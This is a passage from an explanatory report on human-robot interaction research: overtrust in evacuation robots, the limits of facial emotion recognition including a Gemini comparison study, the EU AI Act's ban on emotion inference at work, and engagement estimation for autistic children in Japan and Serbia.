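The effect has therefore held, but more weakly than in 2016. Many people will still follow a robot they have seen fail, often a majority if they are alone with it, but no large study since then has found that everyone followed. All nine participants in *Robot guided emergency evacuation from a simulated space station* followed their robot, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere above about 66%. The participants at Georgia Tech and Merced were mostly or entirely students at American universities. People in countries where fire wardens have more authority, or where robots are more familiar, might follow more or less readily.

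### Why people may have followed

Part of the behaviour may need no special explanation. Let $p_R$ be the probability, in a person's own estimate, that the robot's exit is safe, and $p_M$ the same for the marked exit. Someone who simply takes the safer-looking route follows the robot when

$$p_R > p_M$$

At Georgia Tech, the smoke was in the hallway that participants had come through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the smoke cut $p_M$ from 0.99 to 0.5 and that seeing the robot circle cut $p_R$ from 0.9 to 0.6. The robot's exit would still look better. In the emergency maze, the researchers told participants that about half of people survived without a robot and that those with a bad one typically did not. After the robot failed, $p_R$ was close to 0 and $p_M$ about 0.5, so it made sense to give up the robot. The two results could therefore differ even if nobody in either experiment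 was afraid.

This reasoning does not cover anyone who headed for the dark room, where $p_R$ should have been very low. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers suggested for them. Participants may have known that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. A reader commenting under Schneier (2016), *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, similarly suggests that the robot could have stood in for the experimenter who had told people to follow it. This fits well with the two people who waited beside the robot for instructions, and with a remark from a participant in the online maze: "It felt like a challenge, and I treated it as an emergency as instructed." That person was cooperating with the researchers and may not have been frightened.

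People may also have followed the robot because they deferred to it as a safety device. It had an official-looking sign and lit up when the alarm sounded. Guiding people to a meeting was not its main job, so its failure at that may have seemed irrelevant. But deference cannot fully explain the Merced result, where 69% of people followed a robot that looked and gestured like a person, compared with 46% to 49% for less humanlike robots. Whether people followed was also more closely linked to how much they liked the robot than to how intelligent they rated it, which suggests that they partly treated it as a companion they did not want to let down.

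Time pressure has weaker support as an explanation. The emergency maze had a countdown, yet about half of the participants chose to stop using a robot that had failed. But they made that choice before the clock started, whereas people at Georgia Tech chose while an alarm was ringing.

The effect of fear is the hardest to test. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that people who feel in real danger may trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they hand responsibility to it. The maze results suggest the opposite, but a pretended emergency on a screen may cause little fear. Georgia Tech's account of the 2016 experiment gives no measure of how frightened people were. In the space-station study, people reported that the simulation affected their emotional state, but since everyone followed the robot, the study cannot show whether more frightened people followed more readily. A proper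 test would give people the same robot and the same exits under a mild and a severe alarm, and record signs of arousal such as pupil size or grip strength. The results so far are better evidence that people followed because they felt social pressure and reasonably guessed that the robot knew more than that they followed mainly out of fear.

### Designing for emergencies from data on calm people

Experiments on calm people can mislead a designer. Researchers led by Drexel University had 50 adults talk with one of two versions of the humanoid robot Pepper, one that nodded, gestured and made eye contact and one that hardly moved. When the robot began to interrupt and give irrelevant answers, the expressive version lost more than half of its influence over people's decisions, according to *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, a report by the Israeli news site סרוגים. A designer who knew only this result would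 expect a humanlike robot to lose its followers quickly after a mistake. In the simulated fire at Merced, however, the most humanlike robot made two mistakes and kept the most followers. The studies used different kinds of error and different tasks, so they do not prove that danger reverses the effect, but they give designers good reason not to assume that the Pepper result holds in a fire.

In the terms of the first section, a designer who does so has estimated the person's policy $\pi_H$ under one emotional state $e$ and applied that estimate under another. The mistake is dangerous if the designer relies on people to abandon a faulty robot, because they then have no other protection when it fails.

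Making people trust the robot less is not a good remedy either. Let $b$ be the share of people who would get out without the robot, $p$ the probability that the robot's directions are right, and $f$ the share who follow it. If everyone who follows right directions gets out and nobody who follows wrong ones does, the overall share who get out is

$$S = b + f(p - b)$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the success rate is 70% if half of the people follow the robot and 90% if everyone does. Everyone trusting the robot does harm only if it is less reliable than people are on their own. If the robot could also detect all its failures and make everyone ignore it each time, the success rate would rise to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 95%.

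The Georgia Tech researchers similarly concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or, as The Christian Science Monitor quotes them, "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The timing of that signal matters, because some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down, and the only thing the researchers found that put people off was an error during the emergency itself. A sensible fallback for a robot that has lost its way would be to turn off its lights, lower its arms and tell people to follow the exit signs, since people might keep waiting beside a robot that merely stopped. The behaviour of the Merced students who found their own way when the robot was off gives this some support.

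Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, using beacon lights and forceful gestures, because many people assume an alarm is false and stay where they are. He also puts "do no harm" first among his principles and would rather have no robot than one that increases the risk. These two aims conflict when the robot is wrong, because the commanding manner that gets people to leave can also send them to a blocked exit.

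### What can stand in for a real fire

Safety and ethics limit how much researchers can frighten people to get better data. Wagner explains that someone could panic and get hurt if a false emergency is convincing, that the results are doubtful if it isn't, and that a university's ethics board has to approve the plan. Consent is particularly difficult. The Georgia Tech volunteers did not know the study's true purpose, because a fire they expected would not have surprised them, but this meant they had not agreed to be frightened. Such experiments also have to finish within a few days, before word spreads around the university.

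*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) argues that experiments during real emergencies are impractical and that researchers have an ethical duty to test evacuation robots thoroughly before anyone uses them.

The group tries to compromise by using virtual reality. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a robot leads the participant to a room to hide from a gunman while shots and screams sound outside. In another scenario, simulated people collapse in the smoke. No one can burn or fall down the stairs, and researchers can repeat the same fire hundreds of times with a different robot. But participants can take off the headset, and any who are really terrified have still suffered. The close match between virtual and physical results in the 2025 study is encouraging, but the physical half was also a staged alarm,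 so the match shows only that one safe imitation of a fire can replace another.

Drills in a real building can test things that are hard to test with a headset, such as whether a robot can get through a crowded corridor and whether people at the back can see it. They can also include older people, children and wheelchair users, who are mostly missing from student samples. They are less useful for studying fear, because people usually know or suspect that it is a drill. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, filmed 14 people following a robot and used the videos to predict where evacuees would go next. Because these people were never in danger, a model built from such data is also less informative about frightened evacuees, and robots trained on its simulated evacuees would have the same limitation.

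Recordings and survivors' accounts of real emergencies show how people behave in real danger, without researchers having to create it. They have already corrected the common belief that evacuees panic. Nayyar and Wagner note in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019) that people tend to form crowds and leave in a calm, orderly way. After the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot designed for panicking crowds would be badly prepared for people like these. But footage of a fire without a robot cannot show whether anyone would have followed one, and researchers cannot rerun the fire with a different machine. The footage also shows people at one of the worst moments of their lives, usually without their permission. It may be most useful for checking whether people in virtual fires and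 drills hesitate, group together and choose exits as real evacuees do, before anyone relies on those experiments to predict how people will respond to a robot.

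## A robot that reads concentration as anger

It is still unclear how much fear contributed to people following the evacuation robots. A robot with emotion recognition could estimate a person's fear and adapt to it. Collaborative robots often try to recognise emotions from facial expressions, but people at a workbench may frown when they concentrate, and the robot may mistake the frown for anger.

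### Why a frown can come out as anger

A typical face classifier is a neural network that takes the face from a camera image and computes a score $z_k$ for each label on a fixed list: angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised and neutral. It turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network has to divide a total probability of 1 among its labels, and "concentrating" is not one of them. It will classify a worker squinting at a screw as neutral at best, and as angry or sad if it gives the lowered brow enough weight.

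The training data can make this worse. Many classifiers learn from acted expressions, which are usually exaggerated, as Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) point out in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*. According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, people given only a bare prompt, such as being told that a cousin has died, fall back on the stereotype and frown to show sadness. Professional actors given detailed scenarios are much less predictable. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), they portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency.

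Bayes' theorem shows what happens when a classifier moves from posed faces to a workshop. The probability that someone who scowls is angry is

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{angry})\,P(\text{angry})}{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{angry})\,P(\text{angry}) + P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{not angry})\,P(\text{not angry})}$$

As an invented example, suppose one in seven training pictures shows anger, and people scowl in 90% of the angry pictures and 5% of the others. A scowl in these pictures means anger 75% of the time. Now suppose a worker is angry 2% of the time, scowls in 25% of angry moments, and also scowls in 10% of other moments, mostly from concentration. This worker's scowls mean anger about 5% of the time. A classifier that has learned the first relationship will still apply it in the workshop unless it has information that the situation has changed.

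The surrounding scene can provide that information. *Context Reconsidered* includes a photograph of a woman's face that readers see differently once they learn that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can use the whole image in a similar way. If the person is looking at a paintbrush and a half-painted box is on the table, concentration becomes a more likely reason for the frown. The model can also answer "focused", because it doesn't have to choose from seven labels.

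### Thirty-six handovers

Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 36 video clips of a robot exchanging objects with people who were building and painting a wooden bird feeder. Sixty online observers each watched three clips and described the person's emotions in a sentence or two. The older system combined DeepFace, a face classifier with 94% accuracy reported in an earlier study, with a program that names objects. For one clip, it produced "neutral person, scissors, chair". The newer system was Gemini 2.5, a 2025 Google model, in two versions, Pro and Flash.

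The researchers converted each description into a long list of numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then compared the lists $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when both lists point in the same direction. Flash scored 0.860 against the observers' descriptions, Pro 0.852 and the older system 0.771.

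These differences are too large to be chance, but they partly reflect the form of the answers. The observers and Gemini wrote sentences, while the older system produced a string of words. Hong and colleagues therefore also had Flash answer in the older system's format, giving one of the seven emotion labels followed by up to four objects.

| Compared with the observers' descriptions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older system |
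|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.860 | 0.771 |
| Emotion label and objects, in the same format | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Objects only | 0.789 | 0.771 |
| Emotion label only | 0.808 | 0.799 |

The gap shrinks from 0.089 to 0.039 when both systems use the same format, and to 0.009 when only the emotion labels count. The 0.009 gap is not significant (p = .180). The older system also scored better with its emotion label alone than with objects such as furniture added, so those objects account for some of its original deficit.

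With 36 clips, the test could easily miss a small advantage in choosing emotion labels. But the results suggest that Gemini led mainly because it was free to describe what it detected, since it lost most of its lead when it had to use the same seven labels. The test also varied only the answer format, not the scene. The researchers could have measured how much the surroundings helped by giving Gemini the same faces with everything else cropped out.

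### Errors in both directions

Hong and colleagues also measured how positive or negative the descriptions were, using VADER, a program that adds up scores for individual words and converts the total to a number between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). For each clip, they calculated the difference between the system's score and the observers'. The last column below combines the mean difference $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ into a typical size of error, $\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}$.

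| System | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.583 | 0.376 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.464 | 0.401 | 0.61 |
| Older system | −0.432 | 0.567 | 0.71 |

Perfect agreement with the observers would give a difference of zero. Flash's average difference was further from zero than the older system's, and the typical errors of all three were similar. Hong and colleagues nevertheless interpret the positive differences as a sign that Gemini agreed with the observers, who mostly saw neutral or positive states.

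The paper does not state which score the researchers subtracted from which. Their interpretation makes sense only if they subtracted the observers' score from the system's. The printed examples fit this order. Flash, for instance, described one person as having "a calm and pleasant demeanor". In that case, the older system made people seem more negative than observers thought they were, and Gemini made them seem more positive.

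The figures support the claim that the older system misjudged people as negative. Flash's average score was 0.583 higher than the observers' and cannot exceed +1, so the observers' average was at most 0.417. The older system's average was 0.432 lower than the observers', and therefore below zero, so it must have given some people negative labels. The paper does not report how often the label was "angry", and the label in both of its printed examples was "neutral".

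Gemini's positive errors may come partly from the scoring method, which gives a long description with several pleasant words a more extreme score than a single label. But Gemini also seems to have missed signs of anxiety in one example. An observer noticed concentration together with "a level of concern and slight anxiety" in a person during a poor handover, and both versions of Gemini described the concentration but not the anxiety. A robot that mistakes concentration for anger may apologise or retreat unnecessarily, while one that mistakes anxiety for concentration may carry on when the person wants it to stop. Switching from the older system to Gemini could therefore replace an irritating error with a more dangerous one.

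### An apology to suit the reaction

In the second study, 40 people assembled bags of sweets from materials that a service robot called Temi brought in two loads. The robot made no mistakes in the first round. In each of the other two rounds, it stopped too far away with the second load, by design, then tried again and apologised.

In one of these rounds, the apology was always "Apologies for the delay; here are your items." In the other, Gemini Flash received a short video of the person's reaction, described their emotions and rewrote the apology to match. A person with crossed arms and a slight frown got a sincere apology for a "significant delay", while someone who laughed heard "What a wonderful laugh!" before the apology. The processing took 6.8 seconds, which was acceptable while the robot prepared for its second attempt but would be far too slow to stop the robot's arm before it touched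 someone.

Thirty-one of the 40 participants preferred the adapted apology (95% confidence interval about 62% to 88%). It is less clear whether they preferred it because the robot had recognised their emotions. The interviewer asked whether they preferred "the emotion-aware apology or the non-emotion-aware one", which could have suggested the expected answer. The adapted apologies were also longer and warmer, so a fairer comparison would have included equally warm apologies written without video of the person. Gemini's descriptions matched people's own reports almost equally well among those who preferred the adapted apology (similarity 0.697) and those who didn't (0.678, p = .300), so more accurate recognition did not noticeably increase the preference.

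Trust did not differ significantly between the two apologies. After either one, it was about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale than after the successful round, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals. Participants' comments suggest that they based their trust on whether the robot delivered the items. One said it "wasn't totally trustworthy because it failed twice". Everyone also experienced both failures and may have remembered the first when rating the second, which made a difference harder to detect. The intervals were about 0.6 points wide, so the adapted apology could still have a small benefit.

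The approach annoyed some people, including one participant who found the repeated apology "very disrespectful". Hong and colleagues report that the sceptics were mainly people with experience of robots. Someone who works with the same robot every day would soon have that experience, so the preference might not last beyond the first few shifts.

### What observers see and what people feel

Participants in the second study also described their own emotions after each delivery attempt. Gemini's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.693 to these reports, well below the 0.860 for observers in the first study. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model, like an observer, has access to how people look but not how they feel.

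This is plausible, but the two figures come from different tasks and different kinds of text. The paper also describes the first study's calculation in two ways. In one, the researchers averaged the observers' number lists before comparing them with Gemini's. This would raise the similarity, because averaging smooths out the peculiarities of each description, whereas a participant's report was not averaged with any others. The researchers could separate these effects by having observers describe the videos from the second study and checking whether those descriptions matched the participants' reports any better than Gemini's did.

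The distinction matters whenever observers supply the correct answers for training or testing. Let $E$ be what a person feels, $O$ the observer's label and $M$ the model's. Then

$$\lvert P(M = E) - P(O = E) \rvert \le P(M \ne O)$$

If observers are right 60% of the time and the model agrees with them 90% of the time, the model is right between 50% and 70% of the time. If a report gives only the 90% figure, readers could mistake it for the model's accuracy. People's own accounts of their feelings are imperfect too, since people forget, rationalise and sometimes prefer not to say.

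For this reason, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, 2019) recommend calling such results "agreement" instead of "accuracy". Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to a summary from the laboratory of one of its authors (Child Emotion Lab, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, 2019). A robot can infer anger from a scowl only if scowls are reliable, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning that people who aren't angry rarely do. The pattern also has to hold across people and situations.

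In an analysis of 47 studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, people made the expected face in an average of only 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression had an average correlation of 0.32 with the strength of the emotion, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Even a smile that many psychologists consider a sign of real happiness was uncommon among judo fighters who had just won a match. Eight of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in another, and interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did.

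Few studies report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion, so specificity is mostly unknown. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but conclude that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl alone. How people express emotion also varies between cultures, which makes the inference harder.

Critics can reply that six stock expressions are a poor test of what faces can reveal. People feel and show many more than six emotions, often blended, so a weak match with a few standard faces may mean only that researchers looked for the wrong expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gives this reply some support. The researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish different emotional experiences.

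This is good evidence that natural expressions contain more information than the stock faces capture. But a pattern can be clear across 45,000 videos and still be too weak to identify one worker's feelings at a given moment. The researchers also averaged facial movements over each whole video, while a robot arm may have to decide within a second. Barrett and colleagues do expect detailed measurements of faces to become more useful when combined with the situation, the voice and the person's history. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a machine can now infer from a face, and the cautious view has better support for a robot in a workshop.

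### Adapting to stress under EU law

In the European Union, employers cannot legally use most such systems on workers. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

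The Act's preamble justifies the ban by citing the imbalance of power between employers and workers and the technology's limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Barrett and colleagues used nearly the same three criteria in their review, which the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cites in a footnote. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

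The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, but they define such data broadly, to include faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing rhythm. Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a system that detects a tired driver is allowed. The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic systems must be approved medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer cannot use them to monitor general well-being, burnout or stress.

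A factory robot might slow down when a camera and a wristband indicate that the worker beside it is stressed. If this is meant to make the job more pleasant, the ban almost certainly applies, because the guidelines specifically prohibit measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels. They make an exception where stress creates a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines, and a heavy robot arm might count as one.

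Even then, the employer would have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. This would often be hard. For example, an arm that slows whenever a hand comes within half a metre protects both calm and stressed workers without measuring anyone's stress. An employer that met these conditions still could not use the data to assess the worker's performance.

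The Act treats customers and staff differently. A restaurant could let a delivery robot infer whether diners are annoyed, although the Act classifies such systems as high-risk. Using the robot to do the same with waiters would normally be illegal. The guidelines also place care robots outside the ban. If these robots cannot avoid reading the emotions of staff as well as patients, the operator must make sure that staff are not disadvantaged as a result.

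Some of the ban's boundaries remain unclear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that tired or pained faces are easy to mistake for emotional ones, so a permitted fatigue detector might in practice detect sadness. It also questions whether the ban covers intentions. The ban's text mentions only emotions, but the European Commission reads it as including both. On a broad reading, this could affect robots that predict a worker's next action from posture, as many must to avoid collisions. The safety exception would probably protect that use, but it would be less likely to protect a robot that predicts intentions only to work faster.

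### Responding to a pause

A robot may not need to name an emotion. Under the guidelines, detecting that someone is smiling is allowed, but concluding that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. A robot could likewise respond when a worker stops reaching, pulls a hand back or goes quiet.

This works well when the same response suits every likely cause. If a worker suddenly pulls a hand away from the arm, the arm should stop whether the worker is afraid, annoyed or about to sneeze. In general, if $U(a, e)$ is how good action $a$ is when the person's state is $e$, the most that a robot can gain from knowing the state is

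$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\max_a U(a, e)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_e\big[U(a, e)\big]$$

which is zero when one action is best in every state.

Sometimes the robot's best response depends on why a worker has paused. Suppose that a worker who pauses is concentrating 80% of the time, when the robot should keep quiet, and stuck 20% of the time, when it should offer help. If both mistakes are equally bad, a robot that always keeps quiet does better than one that obeys a classifier with 70% accuracy in either case, because it makes the right choice 80% of the time instead of 70%. The length of the pause may be more useful. If 60% of the workers who have paused for 20 seconds are stuck, the robot should offer help at that point, without estimating how they feel.

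In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve a detective puzzle with a small talking robot that responded partly to their behaviour and worked without hidden human control. One version gave brief answers and, after a long silence, a neutral reminder such as "I'm ready for your next question." The other also offered guidance and encouragement when it inferred that someone was hesitant, struggling or frustrated.

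Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, those with the responsive robot reported much more trust, averaging 67 against 39 on one 100-point scale and 77 against 59 on another. They did not solve significantly more of the puzzle (66% against 60%). When Heron and Lau included the five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the estimated advantage in trust fell by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero. They warn that leaving those sessions out may have inflated the effect, because the robot's behaviour could have influenced whether the conversation broke down.

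The responsive robot differed from the neutral one in so many ways that the result cannot be credited to emotion recognition. It encouraged people in 36% of exchanges, or about 12 times per session, but detected frustration less than once per session on average, so most of the encouragement cannot have been a response to detected frustration. It also gave more useful guidance and often used words like "we" and "let's". The study supports making robots helpful and talkative more than it supports having them tell people "I can tell you're frustrated". A clearer test would have both robots give the same help at the same moments, with only one of them mentioning feelings.

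Silence can be ambiguous too, because a silent person may be thinking, offended or waiting for a robot that failed to hear them. Many of Heron and Lau's participants were not native English speakers, and the researchers noticed before some sessions that communication was difficult. Someone composing a question in a second language, or someone whose hands move slowly, may pause for longer without needing help. A robot that always responded after a few seconds would repeatedly interrupt these people. It could instead learn how long each person usually pauses, and ask whether they want help only when a pause is unusually long for them. Asking would also let them explain the pause themselves.

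## Judging the engagement of autistic children in Japan and Serbia

Some therapists use small humanoid robots in sessions with autistic children, many of whom find robots enjoyable and predictable. Usually a person controls the robot's responses. To act more independently, the robot would have to judge how actively the child is taking part, known as engagement, and change the exercise when engagement drops. It can't always rely on asking, because a child who hardly speaks may not be able to explain a pause. In 2017 and 2018, a group led by Ognjen Rudovic at the MIT Media Lab studied this with children in Japan and Serbia. The results show much more about how autistic children differ from one another than about the two cultures.

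### Thirty-six sessions with one robot

*Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* (Rudovic, Lee and colleagues, 2017) covers 17 children in Japan and 19 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13. Each child had one session of about 25 minutes with a therapist and NAO, a humanoid robot. After some free play, the therapist showed the child cards of happy, sad, angry and frightened faces and made NAO act out each emotion. The child was then asked to choose the card that matched NAO's pose, imitate the pose, and guess how NAO would feel in a short story.

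The researchers measured engagement by how much prompting a child needed. A child who responded at once scored 5, one who complied after two or three repetitions scored 3, and one who walked away scored 0. Two other occupational therapists, one from each country, rated all the videos and agreed on engagement 92.4% of the time. They agreed less often on valence, or how pleasant the child's feelings seemed (75.8%), and on arousal, or how excited the child seemed (67.4%). These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If two raters each gave a 5 to a random 80% of episodes, they would agree at least 64% of the time.

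| Average engagement (0 to 5) | Japan | Serbia |
|---|---|---|
| Matching cards and poses | 4.68 | 3.85 |
| Choosing the right card | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Imitating the robot | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| Story | 4.37 | 4.54 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The fourth may have disappeared because only some children reached the story, and those children engaged easily in both countries.

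The outward signs of engagement also seemed to differ. In Japan, children's average engagement was more closely related to arousal (a correlation of 0.74) than to valence (0.49). In Serbia, it was more closely related to valence (0.69) than to arousal (0.38). A robot that relied on arousal might therefore judge engagement better in Japan. But the groups were small, and a standard test of the difference between the two arousal correlations gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could easily have produced it.

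### What "culture" measured

The two groups of children also differed in age and in the severity of their autistic traits. The Serbian children were almost two years older on average (9.4 against 7.6). Their average score on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale (CARS) was 40.3, which counts as moderate to severe. The Japanese children averaged 31.8, which counts as mild to moderate.

The engagement score also reflects the therapist's habits, because it depends on how often the therapist repeated a request. A child who needs ten seconds to respond will score high with a therapist who waits ten seconds before repeating a request, but low with one who repeats it every three seconds. Only one therapist worked with the children in each country, so nobody can separate this effect from culture.

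Rudovic and colleagues tried to remove the effect of autism severity by comparing only children with CARS scores between 33 and 43, eight from each country. Engagement still differed between the countries, with a reported p-value of 0.05, although the printed test statistic corresponds to about 0.06. The gap was about one standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to two. The rank correlation between severity and engagement also varied widely, from 0.22 among all 19 Serbian children to −0.86 among the eight in this comparison.

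The matching also assumes that a CARS score means the same in both countries. The therapists who ran the sessions rated the children in their own country. If one of them scored the same behaviour five points higher than the other, a Japanese child and a Serbian child who both scored 38 would differ in severity. The researchers did not expect much bias from such experienced therapists, but they declined to claim that culture caused the differences.

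Groups of 17 and 19 children are large enough to show that children differ widely and to try out a method of measurement, but too small for much else. Even if the groups differed only in culture, the true gap between the countries would have to be nearly one standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A better study would use several therapists in each country and have therapists from both countries score the severity of the same children's autism from video.

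Even then, researchers would have to decide who belongs to a culture. In 2025, *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* compared 48 adults in Japan with 49 in the UK. The researchers required each participant to have lived in their country for at least ten years, a cut-off they call arbitrary. It would exclude most of the children who met NAO, because they were younger than ten.

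### A network with a branch for each child

The group next trained a neural network on recordings of 35 of these children. *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (Rudovic, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the network, and the final version of the paper appeared in *Science Robotics*. This time, five trained experts rated valence, arousal and engagement continuously from −1 to +1, and the network learned to predict their average rating.

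The first layer takes in measurements of the face, body, voice, heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. A camera and microphone in the room supplied the first three, and the child wore a wristband for the others. At least one type of measurement was missing in 48% of the data, for instance because a child turned away or refused the wristband. To cope with noise and gaps, the layer compresses the measurements $x$ into 250 numbers. From these, it has to produce both a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the measurements and a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the experts' ratings $y$. Training minimises

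$$0.2\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.8\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$$

so the layer mostly keeps information that helps to predict the ratings. A second layer combines the 250 numbers with the child's 15 CARS ratings. All the children share these two layers.

The network then branches, first by country, then by sex and finally by child. For child $k$, of sex $g$ in country $c$, the prediction is

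$$\hat{y} = f_k\big(f_{c,g}(f_c(h))\big)$$

where $h$ is the output of the shared layers. The researchers first trained an unbranched network on everybody. They copied its layers to make the branches and then adjusted the copies, so a Serbian girl's data changed the shared layers, the Serbian layer, the layer for Serbian girls and her own layers. In a last step, they adjusted each child's own layers separately. Starting from the common network matters because one child's data would be too little to train all these layers from scratch.

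The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| ICC with the experts' average | Valence | Arousal | Engagement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all children | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Personalised network | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Personalisation significantly improved the engagement estimates for 31 of the 35 children, but it improved all three estimates for only 15. It did worse on the two girls in the Japanese group, whose branch of the model had too little data. The significance tests probably make the gains look more certain than they are, because they compare ten random splits of the same recordings.

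The experts' own ICCs were 0.53 for valence, 0.52 for arousal and 0.61 for engagement, a mean of 0.553. The network's 0.59 looks better than human, but the two figures measure different things. The experts' figure compares individual raters, who each make their own errors, while the network's compares it with an average in which many of those errors cancel out. If two raters agree with an ICC of $r$ and use the scale in a similar way, one rater's ICC with the average of the other four should be about

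$$\frac{2r}{1 + r + (1 - r)/4} = \frac{1.106}{1.665} \approx 0.66$$

By this rough estimate, a human expert would still do better than the network. Rudovic and colleagues warn against concluding that the network beats people, though they call it more consistent and less biased. The claim about bias is doubtful, because a network trained on the experts' ratings will learn any bias the experts share.

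### Did the country layer help?

The researchers had good reason to include a country layer. Rudovic observed that large body movements went with high engagement in Japan and with disengagement in Serbia, according to the robotics news site Robohub. If this holds for new children, large movements are a familiar signal with a different meaning, like the raised hand in the first section, and a single rule about movement would fail in one of the two countries.

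The severity of the children's autism or the therapists' habits could also have caused the reversal. The Serbian children moved about more, which often disrupted the wristband's readings. Physiological measurements alone gave an average ICC above 0.50 in Japan but around 0.30 in Serbia. Rudovic and colleagues suggest this may reflect culture, but a restless child of any nationality could cause the same problem.

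We can't tell from comparing the two networks whether the country layer helped, because the personalised network added branches for country, sex and child at once. A network with branches for each child but none for country might have scored just as well. The researchers would have needed to remove one kind of branch at a time to find out.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because each child's training and test data came from the same session. The researchers trained the network on a random 40% of each child's data, used 20% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 40%. The data contained about 500,000 points from 35 children, or nine or ten for each second of a session. If the researchers divided the data point by point, about 99% of the test points would have had a training point within half a second. A network can do well on such a test by detecting that the child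 is sitting much as before. The result therefore shows that the network can extend experts' ratings to the rest of a session after they have rated about ten minutes of it, but not that it could judge the same child's engagement accurately a week later, perhaps with a different therapist or in a worse mood.

### A child the network has not met

A useful therapy robot would have to start working with children whose behaviour nobody has rated. In *CultureNet*, Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks could estimate engagement from face images of 30 children in the Asian and European groups. They evaluated the networks within and across the two cultures, with and without data from the child being assessed. The CultureNet model learns from both groups, then adapts to the target culture and child.

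Networks trained without data from the child being assessed gave poor estimates overall, which the researchers attribute to how differently the children behaved. Adding a small amount of data from that child significantly improved the estimates for the rest of the child's recording. So training on other Serbian children does not seem to be a good substitute for data from the child being assessed. As in the other study, each child had only one session.

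A simple calculation shows when knowing the country could still help. Suppose the robot wants to estimate how much a child usually moves when engaged. It can combine the average for the child's country, $m$, with the average of $n$ observations of the child, $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{estimate} = w\bar{x} + (1 - w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + v/d}$$

Here $v$ is the variance within one child from moment to moment, and $d$ is the variance between children in the same country. If $v$ is four times $d$, the first observation of the child gets a weight of 20% and the average of 16 observations gets 80%. If the children differ more, so that $v$ equals $d$, the weights are 50% and 94%. Knowing a child's country is therefore most useful in the first few minutes. It is less useful the more children in the same country differ from one another, and autistic children differ a great deal.

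### Emotional expression across cultures

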